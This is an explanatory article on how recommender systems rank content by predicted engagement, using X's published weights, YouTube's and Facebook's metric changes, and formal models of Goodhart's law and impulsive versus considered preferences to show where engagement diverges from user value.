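# Proxy measures and user preferences in recommender systems

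## How does a recommender system turn behaviour into a ranking?

A recommender system is software that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos, songs or products, for each user. Social networks, video sites, music services, news apps and online shops all use one because they hold far more items than anyone could look through. The software gives each item a number and uses these numbers to put the items in order. The quantity it tries to make as large as possible is its ranking objective. On most large social platforms, that quantity comes from engagement, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares, watch time and session length. People disagree about how well such behaviour reflects what users want.

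X, formerly Twitter, is the best example to study because it is the only major social network that has published its ranking code. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm*, an analysis of the code released in 2023, describes a standard engagement-prediction algorithm of the kind most major platforms use. X has since replaced that system, and first published the new system's code in January 2026, but both systems predict what the user will do with each post and rank posts by those predictions.

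### From a few thousand posts to thirty-five

When someone opens the "For You" feed, the software first fetches a record of what that person has recently liked, replied to and shared, along with the list of accounts they follow. It then gathers candidate posts from a store of recent posts by those accounts and from a search across everyone else's posts. The search represents the user and each post as a long list of numbers (an embedding) and picks the posts whose embeddings best match the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen, and posts by authors the user has blocked or muted.

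A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, then looks at each remaining post against the user's history. X (2026) adapted it from Grok-1, a language model made by Elon Musk's company xAI. For every post, the network outputs the probability that this particular user will take each of a list of actions. The README file that accompanies the code lists fifteen:

- like, reply, repost, quote, share
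- click on the post, click on the author's profile, expand a photo, view a video, dwell (pause on the post)
- follow the author
- mark "not interested", mute the author, block the author, report the post

The list of predictions has grown since, though readers of the code count them differently. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted walk-through of the August 2026 version, counts about sixty.

Engineers used to supplement such a network with hand-made features and rules of thumb. X says it has removed all of the features and most of the rules. The system's evidence about a user is now almost entirely a record of that user's past actions.

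The software combines the predictions for each post into a single score, sorts the posts by score, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, it ranks a few thousand candidates, keeps 50 and shows 35. The extra 15 are there to replace any spam, violent material or deleted posts that a final round of checks removes after the ranking.

### The weighted sum

The step that matters most here is the one that turns many probabilities into one score. X multiplies each probability by a fixed number, the weight of that action, and adds up the results:

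score = Σ (weight of action *i* × predicted probability of action *i*)

Likes, replies, shares and similar actions have positive weights. "Not interested", mute, block and report have negative weights, so a post the user seems likely to reject loses points.

Take two posts, with invented probabilities. Post A is a friend's holiday photograph: the model gives this user a 0.10 chance of liking it and a 0.01 chance of replying. Post B is a provocative remark about politics, with a 0.02 chance of a like and a 0.05 chance of a reply. In August 2026 a like had a weight of 0.5 and a reply a weight of 5. The scores are then:

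- Post A: 0.5 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.10
- Post B: 0.5 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.26

Post B ranks first, although the user is five times as likely to like post A. With these probabilities, B stays ahead as long as a reply weighs more than twice as much as a like. The README lists a single probability of replying, so a reply that thanks the author and one that insults them add the same amount to the post's score.

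Even a very small predicted chance of rejection can reverse the order. Suppose the model also predicts a 0.005 chance that the user will mark post B "not interested", an action that had a weight of −43.2 in August. That takes 0.216 off B's score and drops it to 0.044, well below A. But this only works for users who tend to press the button. Someone who finds such remarks unpleasant but always replies to them leaves a history that contains only replies.

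All of these numbers are predictions about one viewer, not tallies of what other people have done. For reports, the formula uses the chance that this viewer will report this post, which is normally tiny. As *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains, the formula contains no count of reports or likes. The claim that one report cancels 468 likes (234 divided by 0.5), which spread when the August weights came out, is therefore wrong.

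X's system then adjusts the summed scores. An author's second post in the same batch keeps 62.5% of its score and the third 43.75%, down to a floor of 25%, so that no single author fills the feed. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow keep 75%. Another step gives up some score to make the chosen posts more varied. People at X wrote these rules, which show that even X does not think predicted engagement is all a good feed needs.

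### Where the weights come from

Twitter published a table of weights with its 2023 code. The code X released on 20 January 2026 included the formula but not the weights (PPC Land, 2026), so nobody outside the company could tell whether a reply counted for more than a like. X published the working weights on 13 August, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). X has continued to change them since.

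The table below compares three versions. The 2023 figures come from *How the X (Twitter) Algorithm Works in 2026* (Partridge, 2026), and the August figures come from *X published the real rules of reach* (Foreground Digital, 2026). The latest figures come from *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* (Mick), a user's interpretation of a release that X made shortly after 24 November 2026. A dash means the source gives no separate figure.

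| Predicted action | 2023 | August 2026 | After 24 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.708 |
| Repost | 1 | 1 | – |
| Click | – | 0.4 | 0.274 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 | – |
| Reply between people who follow each other | – | 20 | 20 |
| Reply that the post's author then engages with | 75 | – | – |
| Share by private message | – | 5 | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | – | 20 | 20 |
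| Follow the author | – | 4 | 4 |
| "Not interested" | −74 (with mute and block) | −43.2 | −55.72 |
| Mute the author | see above | −58.8 | −58.8 |
| Block the author | see above | −31.2 | −31.2 |
| Report the post | −369 | −234 | −234 |

The August column is fairly reliable. The weights are in a configuration file, and Foreground Digital, *A Like Is Worth 0.5* and a Business Insider reporter, whose findings Social Media Today relays, all give the same values for likes, replies and copied links. Partridge, in a guide updated in October, still says that X has published no table to match the one from 2023, which is hard to reconcile with three readings of the same file. The last column comes only from Mick, who reads each release with the help of Anthropic's model Claude. He doesn't give the weight of an ordinary reply, but it is probably still 5. In August a reply between mutual followers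 earned 20 points, made up of the ordinary 5 and a bonus of 15, and that total hasn't changed. At 5 points, a reply would be worth about seven likes, down from ten in August and 27 in 2023, and post B would still rank above post A.

Foreground Digital reports that the weights reflect both how much X values an action and how often it happens. A copied link has forty times the weight of a like, but a comment in the source file warns against reading this as forty times the value to the user, or even to X. If users like 2 posts in 100 and copy the link of 1 in 2,000 (invented rates again), then a like contributes 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01 to the average score, and a copied link contributes the same amount, 20 × 0.0005 = 0.01. The large weight only keeps a rare action from having a negligible effect on the sum.

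Still, each weight is partly the company's judgement. No amount of behavioural data can settle how much a reply should count relative to a like, because the data include replies and likes but no common measure for comparing them. X changes its weights often and has raised the penalty for a predicted "not interested" four times since August. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted in 2023 that platforms normally make frequent changes of this kind.

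Outsiders can now check the arithmetic much better than the probabilities, which depend on behavioural records that X keeps private. The training code X later released comes with synthetic data. This is partly why researchers told Engadget, for *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026), that the January release did little to help anyone understand how X works in practice.

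### Behaviour as evidence of what people want

The formula does not measure whether the user is better off for having seen a post. User value here means how good the outcome is for the user, by whatever standard is under discussion. That standard may be enjoyment or what the user would approve of after thinking it over, and formal models call it utility. No platform observes user value directly on any of these readings, so platforms use a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for one they cannot measure. On the most charitable account, the weighted sum of predicted actions is X's proxy for user value. But a company that sells advertising has its own reasons to want people to stay and respond, whether or not they benefit.

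Evidence for a proxy could come from revealed or stated preferences. A revealed preference is inferred from what a person chooses or does. For example, if she watched a video to the end, an observer may infer that she wanted to watch it. A stated preference is what a person reports when asked, in a survey, a star rating or a conversation. The two can disagree, since a user may reply to political provocations every evening and sincerely say that she would like fewer of them.

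Ranking by engagement assumes that what people do shows what they want. X comes close to saying this in its README, which explains that the network uses a person's engagement history to determine what is relevant to them, and that negative weights push down content the person would probably dislike. In *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, an expert objects that a model trained this way treats whatever draws many reactions as interesting to others, even though insults and outrage draw a disproportionate share of reactions. This is an opinion rather than a measurement, but Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm*, trace a mismatch between the feed and its users' values to tensions among the kinds of engagement.

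The assumption that a user's behaviour shows what she wants can be wrong even when the predictions are accurate. A model that forecast every like and reply without error would still rank post B above post A, even if the user wished she had not seen B. Most of the trouble with engagement ranking comes from inferring what she wants from what she does, and better prediction does not improve that inference.

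Designers had good reasons to rely on behaviour, mainly that it supplies so much data. A network that predicts one person's response to one post needs an enormous number of past responses to learn from, and behaviour provides them at no extra cost, within seconds, from practically everyone who opens the app. Partridge cites figures showing that Twitter's pipeline ran about 5 billion times a day in 2023. Ratings are scarcer because answering a question takes effort and most people don't bother, and those who do may not resemble those who don't. X's current code can place a survey at the twelfth position in the feed, but only on some visits, and nobody would put up with a question after each of 35 posts.

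There is also a reasonable argument that behaviour is better evidence of what people want than their survey answers. Economists have long preferred to infer preferences from choices, because people have to give something up when they choose but not when they answer a survey. People also misremember what they enjoyed and tend to report the tastes they would like to have. The strength of the evidence depends on the action. A user who blocks an author almost certainly does not want to see more from that author, but a reply is much weaker evidence because people reply both to what delights them and to what makes them angry.

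X seems to have reached a similar view of at least some replies. In November 2026 it added labels for posts that appear to fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X's description, which Mick quotes, the ranking ignores the predicted replies of a post with the reply label. He can't confirm that the change is live, because one switch is missing from the public code. X added the labels because authors had learned what the formula rewards and written posts to suit it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become a worse measure once it is made a target.

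## Why does a measure of user value get worse when a system optimises it?

Goodhart's law is older than any recommender system. In a 1975 article on monetary policy, the British economist Charles Goodhart wrote that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern gave the law its more familiar wording in 1997, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Manheim's *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (2020) credits the social scientist Donald Campbell with noticing the problem before Goodhart.

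A recommender optimises for its proxy every time it sorts a list. Predicted replies might track user value quite well across all the posts on X, but the user sees only the 35 with the highest scores, and a proxy that is accurate on average can still be badly wrong about those. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several of them often occur together.

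### Selecting on noise

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form of Goodhart's law. An imperfect proxy equals the true value plus some error, so a system that picks the items with the highest scores is partly picking those with the largest errors.

Suppose that the value of posts to a user has mean 0 and variance 1, and that the proxy adds independent noise with mean 0 and variance 3, both normally distributed. The scores then have variance 1 + 3 = 4, and only a quarter of that variation comes from value. For normal variables, the best estimate of a post's value is therefore a quarter of its score:

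expected value = score × 1 / (1 + 3)

A post that scores 4 has an expected value of 1. The other 3 points are error, perhaps because the model overestimated this user's interest in the subject.

The gap grows with the number of candidates. Among 1,000 such posts, the highest score will be about 6.5 on average, and the post with that score will be worth about 1.6. The most valuable post will be worth about 3.2. With this proxy, the system gets half the value it would get with a perfect measure, however many posts it ranks.

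Still, 1.6 is much better than the 0 that a random post would be worth, and a higher score always means a higher expected value. Under regressional Goodhart, users get less value than the scores predict, but selecting posts by score still helps them.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as the easiest variant to correct, because the designer can use Bayes' rule to calculate how far to shrink each score towards the average. If all the scores are equally noisy, shrinking them corrects the predicted values without changing the ranking. The ranking can change when some scores are noisier than others. A post that scores 3 with a noise variance of 1 has an expected value of 1.5, so it should rank above the post that scored 4. Manheim and Garrabrant's argument applies to any inexact measure, so no correction removes the effect entirely.

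### When more of the proxy means less value

The other three variants can leave users worse off than if the system had optimised less.

In extremal Goodhart, the relation between proxy and value breaks down at extreme scores. Suppose an evening of *t* hours of video is worth *t* − *t*²/4 to a viewer (an invented formula). The value peaks at two hours, returns to zero at four and is negative after that. A designer whose data come from people who watch for less than an hour sees something close to a straight line and concludes that more watching is better. If the system then gets the viewer to watch for five hours, the value falls to −1.25. Here the designer fitted too simple a formula to too narrow a range. Manheim and Garrabrant also allow for cases where a different process takes over at the extreme, as when the longest sessions come from people who have fallen asleep with a video playing.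 *Embedded Agency* treats extremal Goodhart as especially worrying because it often comes with little or no warning.

Causal Goodhart occurs when the system raises the proxy in a way that doesn't raise the value. If a viewer has to pick each video, watching a second one is decent evidence that she wanted to. Once the platform starts the next video automatically, watch time goes up, but part of it no longer reflects a choice. Manheim and Garrabrant compare this to a teacher changing pupils' grades without improving their learning. The viewer is worse off if she loses sleep because of the extra watching.

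Asking users what they want may not help, because the system may have influenced their answers. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) simulates a user who is most satisfied by content close to a fixed taste. After each item, the algorithm asks whether the user would like more or less of some quality, and it uses the answer to choose the next item. Addiction to past content biases the answers, so the algorithm's earlier choices distort its later ones. The gap between measured and actual satisfaction had a heavy tail, meaning that very large errors were not especially rare. The reassuring result for normal noise then no longer holds, because a very high score may be almost all error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider such a simple model compelling evidence about real platforms, but it suggests that feedback loops make over-optimisation more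 dangerous.

Adversarial Goodhart involves other people with their own goals. A creator who knows that the platform ranks by clicks can write a title that promises something the video does not contain. Users waste time finding this out, and creators with honest titles fall in the ranking. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish people who merely exploit a metric from people whom the metric's owner pays to raise it. They call the second case a cobra effect, after a possibly apocryphal story in which British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A video site that shares advertising revenue with creators sets up this kind of incentive, intentionally or not.

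### What happens to the things an objective leaves out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when an incomplete objective is bound to do harm. In their model, people value several attributes of the world, and more of any attribute is always better. Because resources such as users' attention or screen space are limited, the system eventually reaches a point where it can increase one attribute only by reducing another. The designer can include only some of the attributes in the objective, which the system then increases step by step as far as possible.

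If this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective. That would increase the score, so the process would not yet have settled.

In the paper's worked example, the designer of a recommender cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of these four attributes. Because attention is limited, the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement quality. The feed starts out chronological or random, with plenty of diversity and well-being. The table below follows one path through this example, using invented starting values and assuming that no attribute can fall below zero.

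| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises throughout, while total value rises by a quarter and then falls below its starting point. A designer who checked on users after the first few months would find them better off and might reasonably decide to continue optimising. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell find that value eventually drops below its starting level for every pair of attributes the designer could have chosen.

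Whether the loss can be arbitrarily large depends on two conditions in their main theorem. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either infeasible or worse than any chosen standard, which diminishing returns tend to ensure. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. The second condition is doubtful for a feed, because diversity cannot go below a single kind of content and users can close the app. The model is therefore more convincing about the direction of the change than about its size. It also assumes that the system optimises to the limit, whereas a real platform may stop while it is still finding improvements that help everyone.

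Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The first is for the system to hold the omitted attributes constant. Every gain in a suitable objective is then a real gain, but the designer must first know what those attributes are. The second is for the designer to keep changing the objective. At each step she includes the attributes on which extra resources would currently do the most good, lets the system run briefly, and then chooses again. This reliably helps as long as the system never reduces an omitted attribute without improving the objective in return. If the system might do that, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once.

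Platforms have changed their objectives repeatedly, but the remedy requires knowing which attribute users are short of, and platforms lack that knowledge. A designer who could see this would have much less need of a proxy.

### When a click hides how much someone cares

A count of clicks omits how much a user enjoys each item. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (Besbes, Kanoria and Kumar, 2024) calculates how much this omission can reduce the value users get from recommendations. In its model, every user chooses the best option on offer, unlike in models where people watch on impulse, against their own judgement.

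On each visit the platform recommends two items, and the user takes one or neither. Popular items have a basic value of 1 for everyone. Niche items are worth −1 to most people and (1 − *p*)/*p* to a small fraction *p* of users, called fans. If one user in 100 is a fan, niche items are worth 99 to that user. The average value of a niche item across all users is therefore 0, the same as taking nothing. Each option's value also varies randomly from visit to visit. Engagement is the number of visits on which the user takes something, so an item that a fan loves and an item that another user mildly likes each add one.

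Besbes and colleagues prove that when fans of a niche item are rare enough, the platform maximises engagement by never recommending it, so it never learns who the fans are. With two popular items, users already take something on about 84% of visits. Finding a fan can add at most the other 16%, while recommending the niche item to anyone else risks a visit on which they take nothing.

An alternative called PEAR starts by offering one popular and one niche item. After every choice, it updates its estimate of the chance that the user is a fan, and it switches to two popular items when that estimate falls below its starting level. If fans are very rare, it switches the first time the user passes over the niche item. Users who are not fans pick the niche item about 9% of the time by chance, so on average they see a mixed pair only 1.1 times.

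How much the platform loses by running this short test depends on how much weight it gives to later visits. The table compares PEAR with the policy that maximises engagement.

| Weight of each visit relative to the one before | Change in engagement | Change in user value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10.6% | +29.3% |
| 0.9 | −1.2% | +51.1% |
| 0.99 | −0.12% | +53.4% |
| 0.999 | −0.011% | +53.7% |

A patient platform loses almost no engagement, and its users get over 50% more value. The platform recovers this value without a survey by offering some variety early on and observing what people choose.

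The 50% figure deserves some suspicion, though. It stays high as fans become rarer because Besbes and colleagues assume, rather than measure, that rarer fans are keener. If a fraction *p* of users are fans, each fan gains about 1/*p*, so the average gain is about 1 per user, on top of the 1.86 they had before. In simulations with other distributions of taste, and a platform that doesn't know them in advance, they again find a large gain in value for a tiny loss of engagement, provided that niche items suit few enough people. They leave open what happens with many kinds of niche content. A real platform has thousands, and would need to test far more than one of them on each user.

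### Stars

Netflix and YouTube both used to ask viewers to rate videos from one to five stars. Netflix at first based its personal recommendations entirely on these ratings, and at one point had more than 10 billion of them, according to Variety.

Netflix's star ratings reflected what members were willing to praise, which was not always what they watched. In a 2012 engineering post, reproduced in KDnuggets' *Netflix Recommendations* (2012), Netflix explained that ranking by predicted rating alone could produce titles that were too niche or unfamiliar, and could leave out ones that a member would want to watch but not rate highly. Members gave documentaries five stars and silly films three, but watched the silly films more often. In 2017 Netflix replaced the stars with a thumbs up or down, which had drawn 200% more ratings in a test. Variety reports that by then the company considered behaviour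 more important than any kind of rating.

YouTube had a different problem with its star ratings. Viewers used them as a seal of approval, as YouTube's *Five Stars Dominate Ratings* explains, and rarely rated videos they found mediocre. A YouTube manager told eWeek that more than 90% of videos had five stars and most of the rest had one star. The site switched to likes and dislikes in 2010.

Neither the YouTube story nor the Netflix story is a clear case of Goodhart's law. YouTube's star ratings carried little information because of how people used them, whether or not a system optimised for them. On Netflix, the documentaries may have deserved their five stars. The company took the gap between ratings and viewing as a reason to trust viewing, but a member who watches silly films every night might agree with her ratings and regret her habits. Thumbs ratings also discard information, since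 a film someone loved gets the same mark as one they found good enough.

### From clicks to watch time

YouTube's 2012 change is a much clearer example. Until then, its search results and suggested videos favoured videos with many views, and a click was enough to count as a view. As YouTube admitted that year, this rewarded videos that attracted clicks over those that kept people watching, and some creators had responded with suggestive thumbnails.

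In a 2021 account for YouTube, its vice-president of engineering, Cristos Goodrow, describes someone looking for highlights of a Wimbledon match. She clicks on a video that seems to show the match but finds a fan talking about it in a bedroom, and the same thing happens with the next video. Each failed attempt adds a view, so a bad search could count for more than a good one under YouTube's old measure, which was the number of views.

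On 15 March 2012 YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in its suggestions, and later in search. The company expected people to watch longer when they found something they liked, and said that longer viewing would also bring in more revenue. Views immediately fell by 20%. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, just as many people were visiting as before, and average watch time had reached four minutes by May, up from one minute a year earlier. This is strong evidence that many of the old clicks had been worth little to users.

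Creators adapted within months. YouTube reported that some made their videos shorter so that a larger share of viewers would finish them, while others made them longer to accumulate viewing minutes. YouTube told creators that both approaches were mistaken because the system measured how much a video added to the whole viewing session.

The more serious complaint was that watch time rewarded outlandish and offensive videos, a view Fortune (2019) attributes to critics inside and outside the company. Goodrow concedes part of this in YouTube's own account. He writes that not all watch time is equal, and recalls staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. In 2015 the company noticed sensational tabloid material on its home pages and demoted it. It also began to survey viewers and predict their answers, which brought star ratings back as one input among many.

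Goodrow denies that the worst material held people's attention best. He reports that flat-earth videos get far fewer views on average than other videos, and that watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months after YouTube demoted tabloid content. Even if average views are low, a recommender can still find the few people who will watch such a video for hours. When YouTube began in 2019 to demote "borderline" videos, which nearly break its rules, US watch time from recommending them to non-subscribers fell by 70%, so there had been a good deal to remove. The 0.5% rise suggests that the system had not been maximising watch time even over a period of months, perhaps because a sensational video keeps a viewer watching tonight but makes her less likely to come back.

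YouTube no longer describes any single measure as decisive. One of its directors told PPC Land that the weight of each signal varies with the person, the moment and the device. Time spent may matter more on a television and likes more on a phone, where liking takes less effort.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

By 2017 Facebook had reason to doubt time spent as a measure of success. Professionally made video was taking up a growing share of that time, and Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research that passive viewing was worse for people than contact with friends. In January 2018 the company announced a new aim for its News Feed, "meaningful social interactions". Mosseri (2018), then head of News Feed, explained in *Bringing People Closer Together* that Facebook would predict which posts people would want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher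 up. He also foresaw some of the gaming, and promised to keep demoting posts that goad people into commenting.

Zuckerberg presented the change as a sacrifice and expected people to spend less time on Facebook. According to internal documents described in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), the company was also responding to a decline in comments, likes and reshares through 2017, and staff feared that users would eventually leave.

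Facebook measured its success in points. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points according to how closely the people were connected. Some results were good. Time spent fell as Zuckerberg had predicted, the decline in comments slowed, and users found posts shared by close connections more meaningful than those from distant acquaintances.

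The points also rewarded arguments. A BuzzFeed post called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" drew 16,000 comments, many from people criticising BuzzFeed or arguing about race. If every comment had counted as significant, they would have earned as many points as 480,000 likes. BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or underperform. In Poland, one political party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. Facebook's researchers heard similar complaints from parties in Spain, Taiwan and India.

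These witnesses all had an interest in blaming the algorithm. BuzzFeed's traffic had fallen by 13%, and political parties could blame Facebook for their own attacks on rivals. But Facebook's data scientists reached a similar view from their own work, and when they surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt that their feeds had got worse. A comment from a friend had been reasonable evidence of a valuable exchange, but it became weaker evidence when Facebook raised the reward for comments and so gave publishers and parties more reason to provoke them.

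Facebook disputed the wider conclusions. Its spokesman Andy Stone pointed out that partisan divisions in the United States had been growing for decades before the platform existed. In *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong*, Clegg (2021), then Facebook's vice-president of global affairs, accused the newspaper of quoting selectively. He argued that the company turns down some of its researchers' proposals because the side effects would be worse than the problem, but he didn't discuss the 2018 change itself. Lars Backstrom, who oversaw ranking, told Hagey and Horwitz that people will find ways to exploit any optimisation, and that the company had a team to deal with this.

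That team had found a promising fix. Part of the formula boosted posts that Facebook expected to attract comments and shares as they travelled down a chain of reshares. Weakening that part for political and health posts reduced false content in early tests, and Facebook adopted the change for those subjects in spring 2020. When the team proposed extending it, Zuckerberg was open to a test but would not launch the change if it meant "a material tradeoff with MSI impact", according to a colleague's memo. MSI stood for meaningful social interactions, the metric that the change was meant to correct, so the change could launch only if it did not lower that metric much. In August 2021 Facebook said that it was expanding tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political content. Backstrom said that, for sensitive subjects such as politics, the downsides of relying on engagement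 outweighed the benefits.

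## Why might people keep watching what they do not want?

Besbes and colleagues assumed that users always choose the best option on offer. Goodrow's late nights watching random YouTube videos do not fit that assumption, since he chose the videos but later thought of better uses for the time. A person's preferences are inconsistent when they conflict in this way, for example when she wants one option on impulse but prefers another on reflection. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that such conflicts can mislead a platform even if its only goal is to make its users happy.

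A party guest may eat nearly a whole bowl of potato chips before she notices. Her host might conclude that she loves chips and refill the bowl. She may love them, or she may be hoping he will put the bowl somewhere else, in which case refilling it makes things worse. He could more safely refill a bowl of salad. People also differ, since some can't stop eating nuts and others can.

A platform that ranks by engagement is in a similar position to the host, but it can search far more content for whatever people consume most, and it usually has no equivalent of a nutrition label.

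### The model

Kleinberg and colleagues divide the user into an impulsive self and a considered self, which they call system 1 and system 2. They treat the considered self's preferences as the user's real ones. The user goes through a feed one item at a time, and four numbers determine how the visit turns out:

- *v* is the average value of an item to her considered self, for as long as she still wants more.
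- *W* is the value of whatever else she could do in the time one item takes.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that her considered self still wants more. Once she has had enough, further items are worth nothing to her.
- *p* is the chance that an item appeals to impulse, in which case she goes on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".

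A user decides on reflection whether to open the app, taking into account what she will do on impulse once she is using it.

A user's visit has two parts. During the first, she wants to be there, so it doesn't matter whether impulse would also have kept her. After each item, she has had enough with probability 1 − *q*, so this part lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, just as rolling a six takes six throws on average. She gains *v* and gives up *W* with each item, so this part is worth (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) to her on average.

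In the second part she has had enough but has not left. Impulse carries her on to one more item with probability *p*, to another after that with probability *p*², and so on. The average number of extra items is *p* + *p*² + *p*³ + …, which equals *p*/(1 − *p*). Each of them costs her *W* and gives her nothing. For the whole visit:

expected utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

expected session length = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

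If using the platform would give a user negative utility, she stays away, and her utility and session length are both zero. The platform can observe only session length. It wants to raise utility, but it assumes that people who stay longer are happier, so it picks the content that keeps them longest.

Suppose *v* = 3, *W* = 1 and *q* = 0.8. With *p* = 0, the user looks at 5 items and gets a utility of 2/0.2 = 10. The platform then tries content that is equally valuable but much more moreish, with *p* = 0.9. Impulse now adds 0.9/0.1 = 9 unwanted items, so her session grows to 14 items and her utility falls to 1. If the platform tested the two feeds on different groups of users, it would see sessions almost triple in length and choose the worse feed.

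If *p* rises further, to 10/11, the unwanted items reduce her utility by 10, which cancels the whole benefit of the visit. Just above that point she quits, and the average session drops from 15 items to none. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to going "cold turkey", and remark that people who announce they are deleting their accounts are often the heaviest users. Her departure would look inexplicable to the platform, because every earlier measurement had shown her engagement rising.

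A feed that doesn't appeal to impulse at all can also produce a session of 14 items. If *p* = 0 and *q* = 13/14, the user wants all 14 items and gets a utility of 2 × 14 = 28. That is 28 times what she gets from the moreish feed, with the same average session length.

Things that grab people's attention are often more enjoyable on reflection too, so a platform need not always avoid moreish content. The table below compares the feed described above, where value stays at 3, with one where value rises with moreishness, so that *v* = 3 + *p*. In both cases *q* = 0.8 and *W* = 1.

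| *p* | Session length if she visits | Utility when *v* = 3 | Utility when *v* = 3 + *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 | 11.5 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 | 5.5 |
| 0.92 | 16.5 | stays away | 3.1 |
| 0.95 | 24 | stays away | stays away |

When value rises with *p*, utility peaks at about *p* = 0.55, where a session lasts just over 6 items. A platform that increases engagement helps its users up to that point and harms them beyond it. Sessions are longest, at almost 20 items, when *p* is about 0.94, where the visit is worth nothing to users.

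### When is engagement a good guide?

Kleinberg and colleagues prove two general results about this, Theorems 3.1 and 3.2 in the first version of the paper (4.1 and 4.2 in a later one). They show in Theorem 3.1 that if a platform's most engaging content differs from the content that is best for users, the most engaging content must have either a higher *p*, or both a higher *q* and a lower *v*.

To prove this, suppose the most engaging content is no more moreish than the best content. Then it does not produce more unwanted items, so its longer sessions must come from a higher *q*. If its items were also at least as valuable, users would get at least as much from it as from the best content. That contradicts the assumption that the best content is better, so its items must be worth less.

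A higher *q* with a lower *v* can leave a user worse off without any failure of self-control. In the first version of the paper, Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to know how to pair her AirPods with her phone. One clear video might be worth 10 to her, and she would stop after watching it (*q* = 0), so with *W* = 1 her utility is 9. If the videos are vague and worth 2 each, she might watch an average of five (*q* = 0.8). Her utility is then 5, although she chose every video deliberately. These numbers are invented. The Wimbledon fan whose failed searches raised YouTube's view count had the same problem.

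Theorem 3.2 gives conditions under which maximising engagement is nearly harmless. Suppose that no available content has a *p* above some limit α, and that the value of every kind of content is within β of a common figure *v*₀. Then the most engaging content costs the user at most

2β × (session length with the best content) + α(*v*₀ + β)/(1 − α)

compared with the best content. If α = 0.1, β = 0.1, *v*₀ = 3 and the best content produces sessions of 5 items, the loss is at most 1 + 0.34 = 1.34. With *v* = 3 and *q* = 0.8, that would leave a user with at least 8.7 out of a possible 10. If α were 0.9, the second term alone would be 27.9, and the bound would guarantee nothing.

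These conditions are quite restrictive. The theorem requires all content to be worth about the same, but people need a recommender mainly because some items are worth far more to them than others. Engagement can still be a good guide when the conditions fail. If a platform can raise *q* and *v* together while *p* stays at zero, for instance, the most engaging content is also the best. But the platform would have to know something about *p* and *v* to be sure of this.

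### Breaks, autoplay and visitor numbers

Some apps let users add reminders to take a break. In the model, a break is an item with low moreishness, low value and a high *q*, because it does little to satisfy the need that brought the user to the app. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that a random mixture of items behaves like a single kind of content with the items' average *p*, *q* and *v*, which makes the effect of breaks easy to calculate.

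Suppose one item in ten is a break with *p* = 0, *v* = 0 and *q* = 1. On the moreish feed, the breaks lower *p* from 0.9 to 0.81 and *v* from 3 to 2.7, and raise *q* from 0.8 to 0.82. The session shrinks from 14 items to 9.8, and utility rises from 1 to 5.2. On a feed with *p* = 0.1, the same breaks lower utility from 9.9 to 9.3, because they mostly interrupt someone who wants to keep watching.

A platform can learn from how people respond to breaks. If many users leave as soon as one appears, they were probably staying on impulse. If more and more users turn breaks on as the platform raises engagement, the increase is probably making them worse off.

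Autoplay instead raises *p*, because the next video starts before the considered self can decide. Its effect also depends on the content. If a platform introduces autoplay and viewing of celebrity gossip rises much more than viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish. Kleinberg and colleagues warn that such conclusions depend on the designer's idea of how a feature affects users, which cannot be learned from the data alone.

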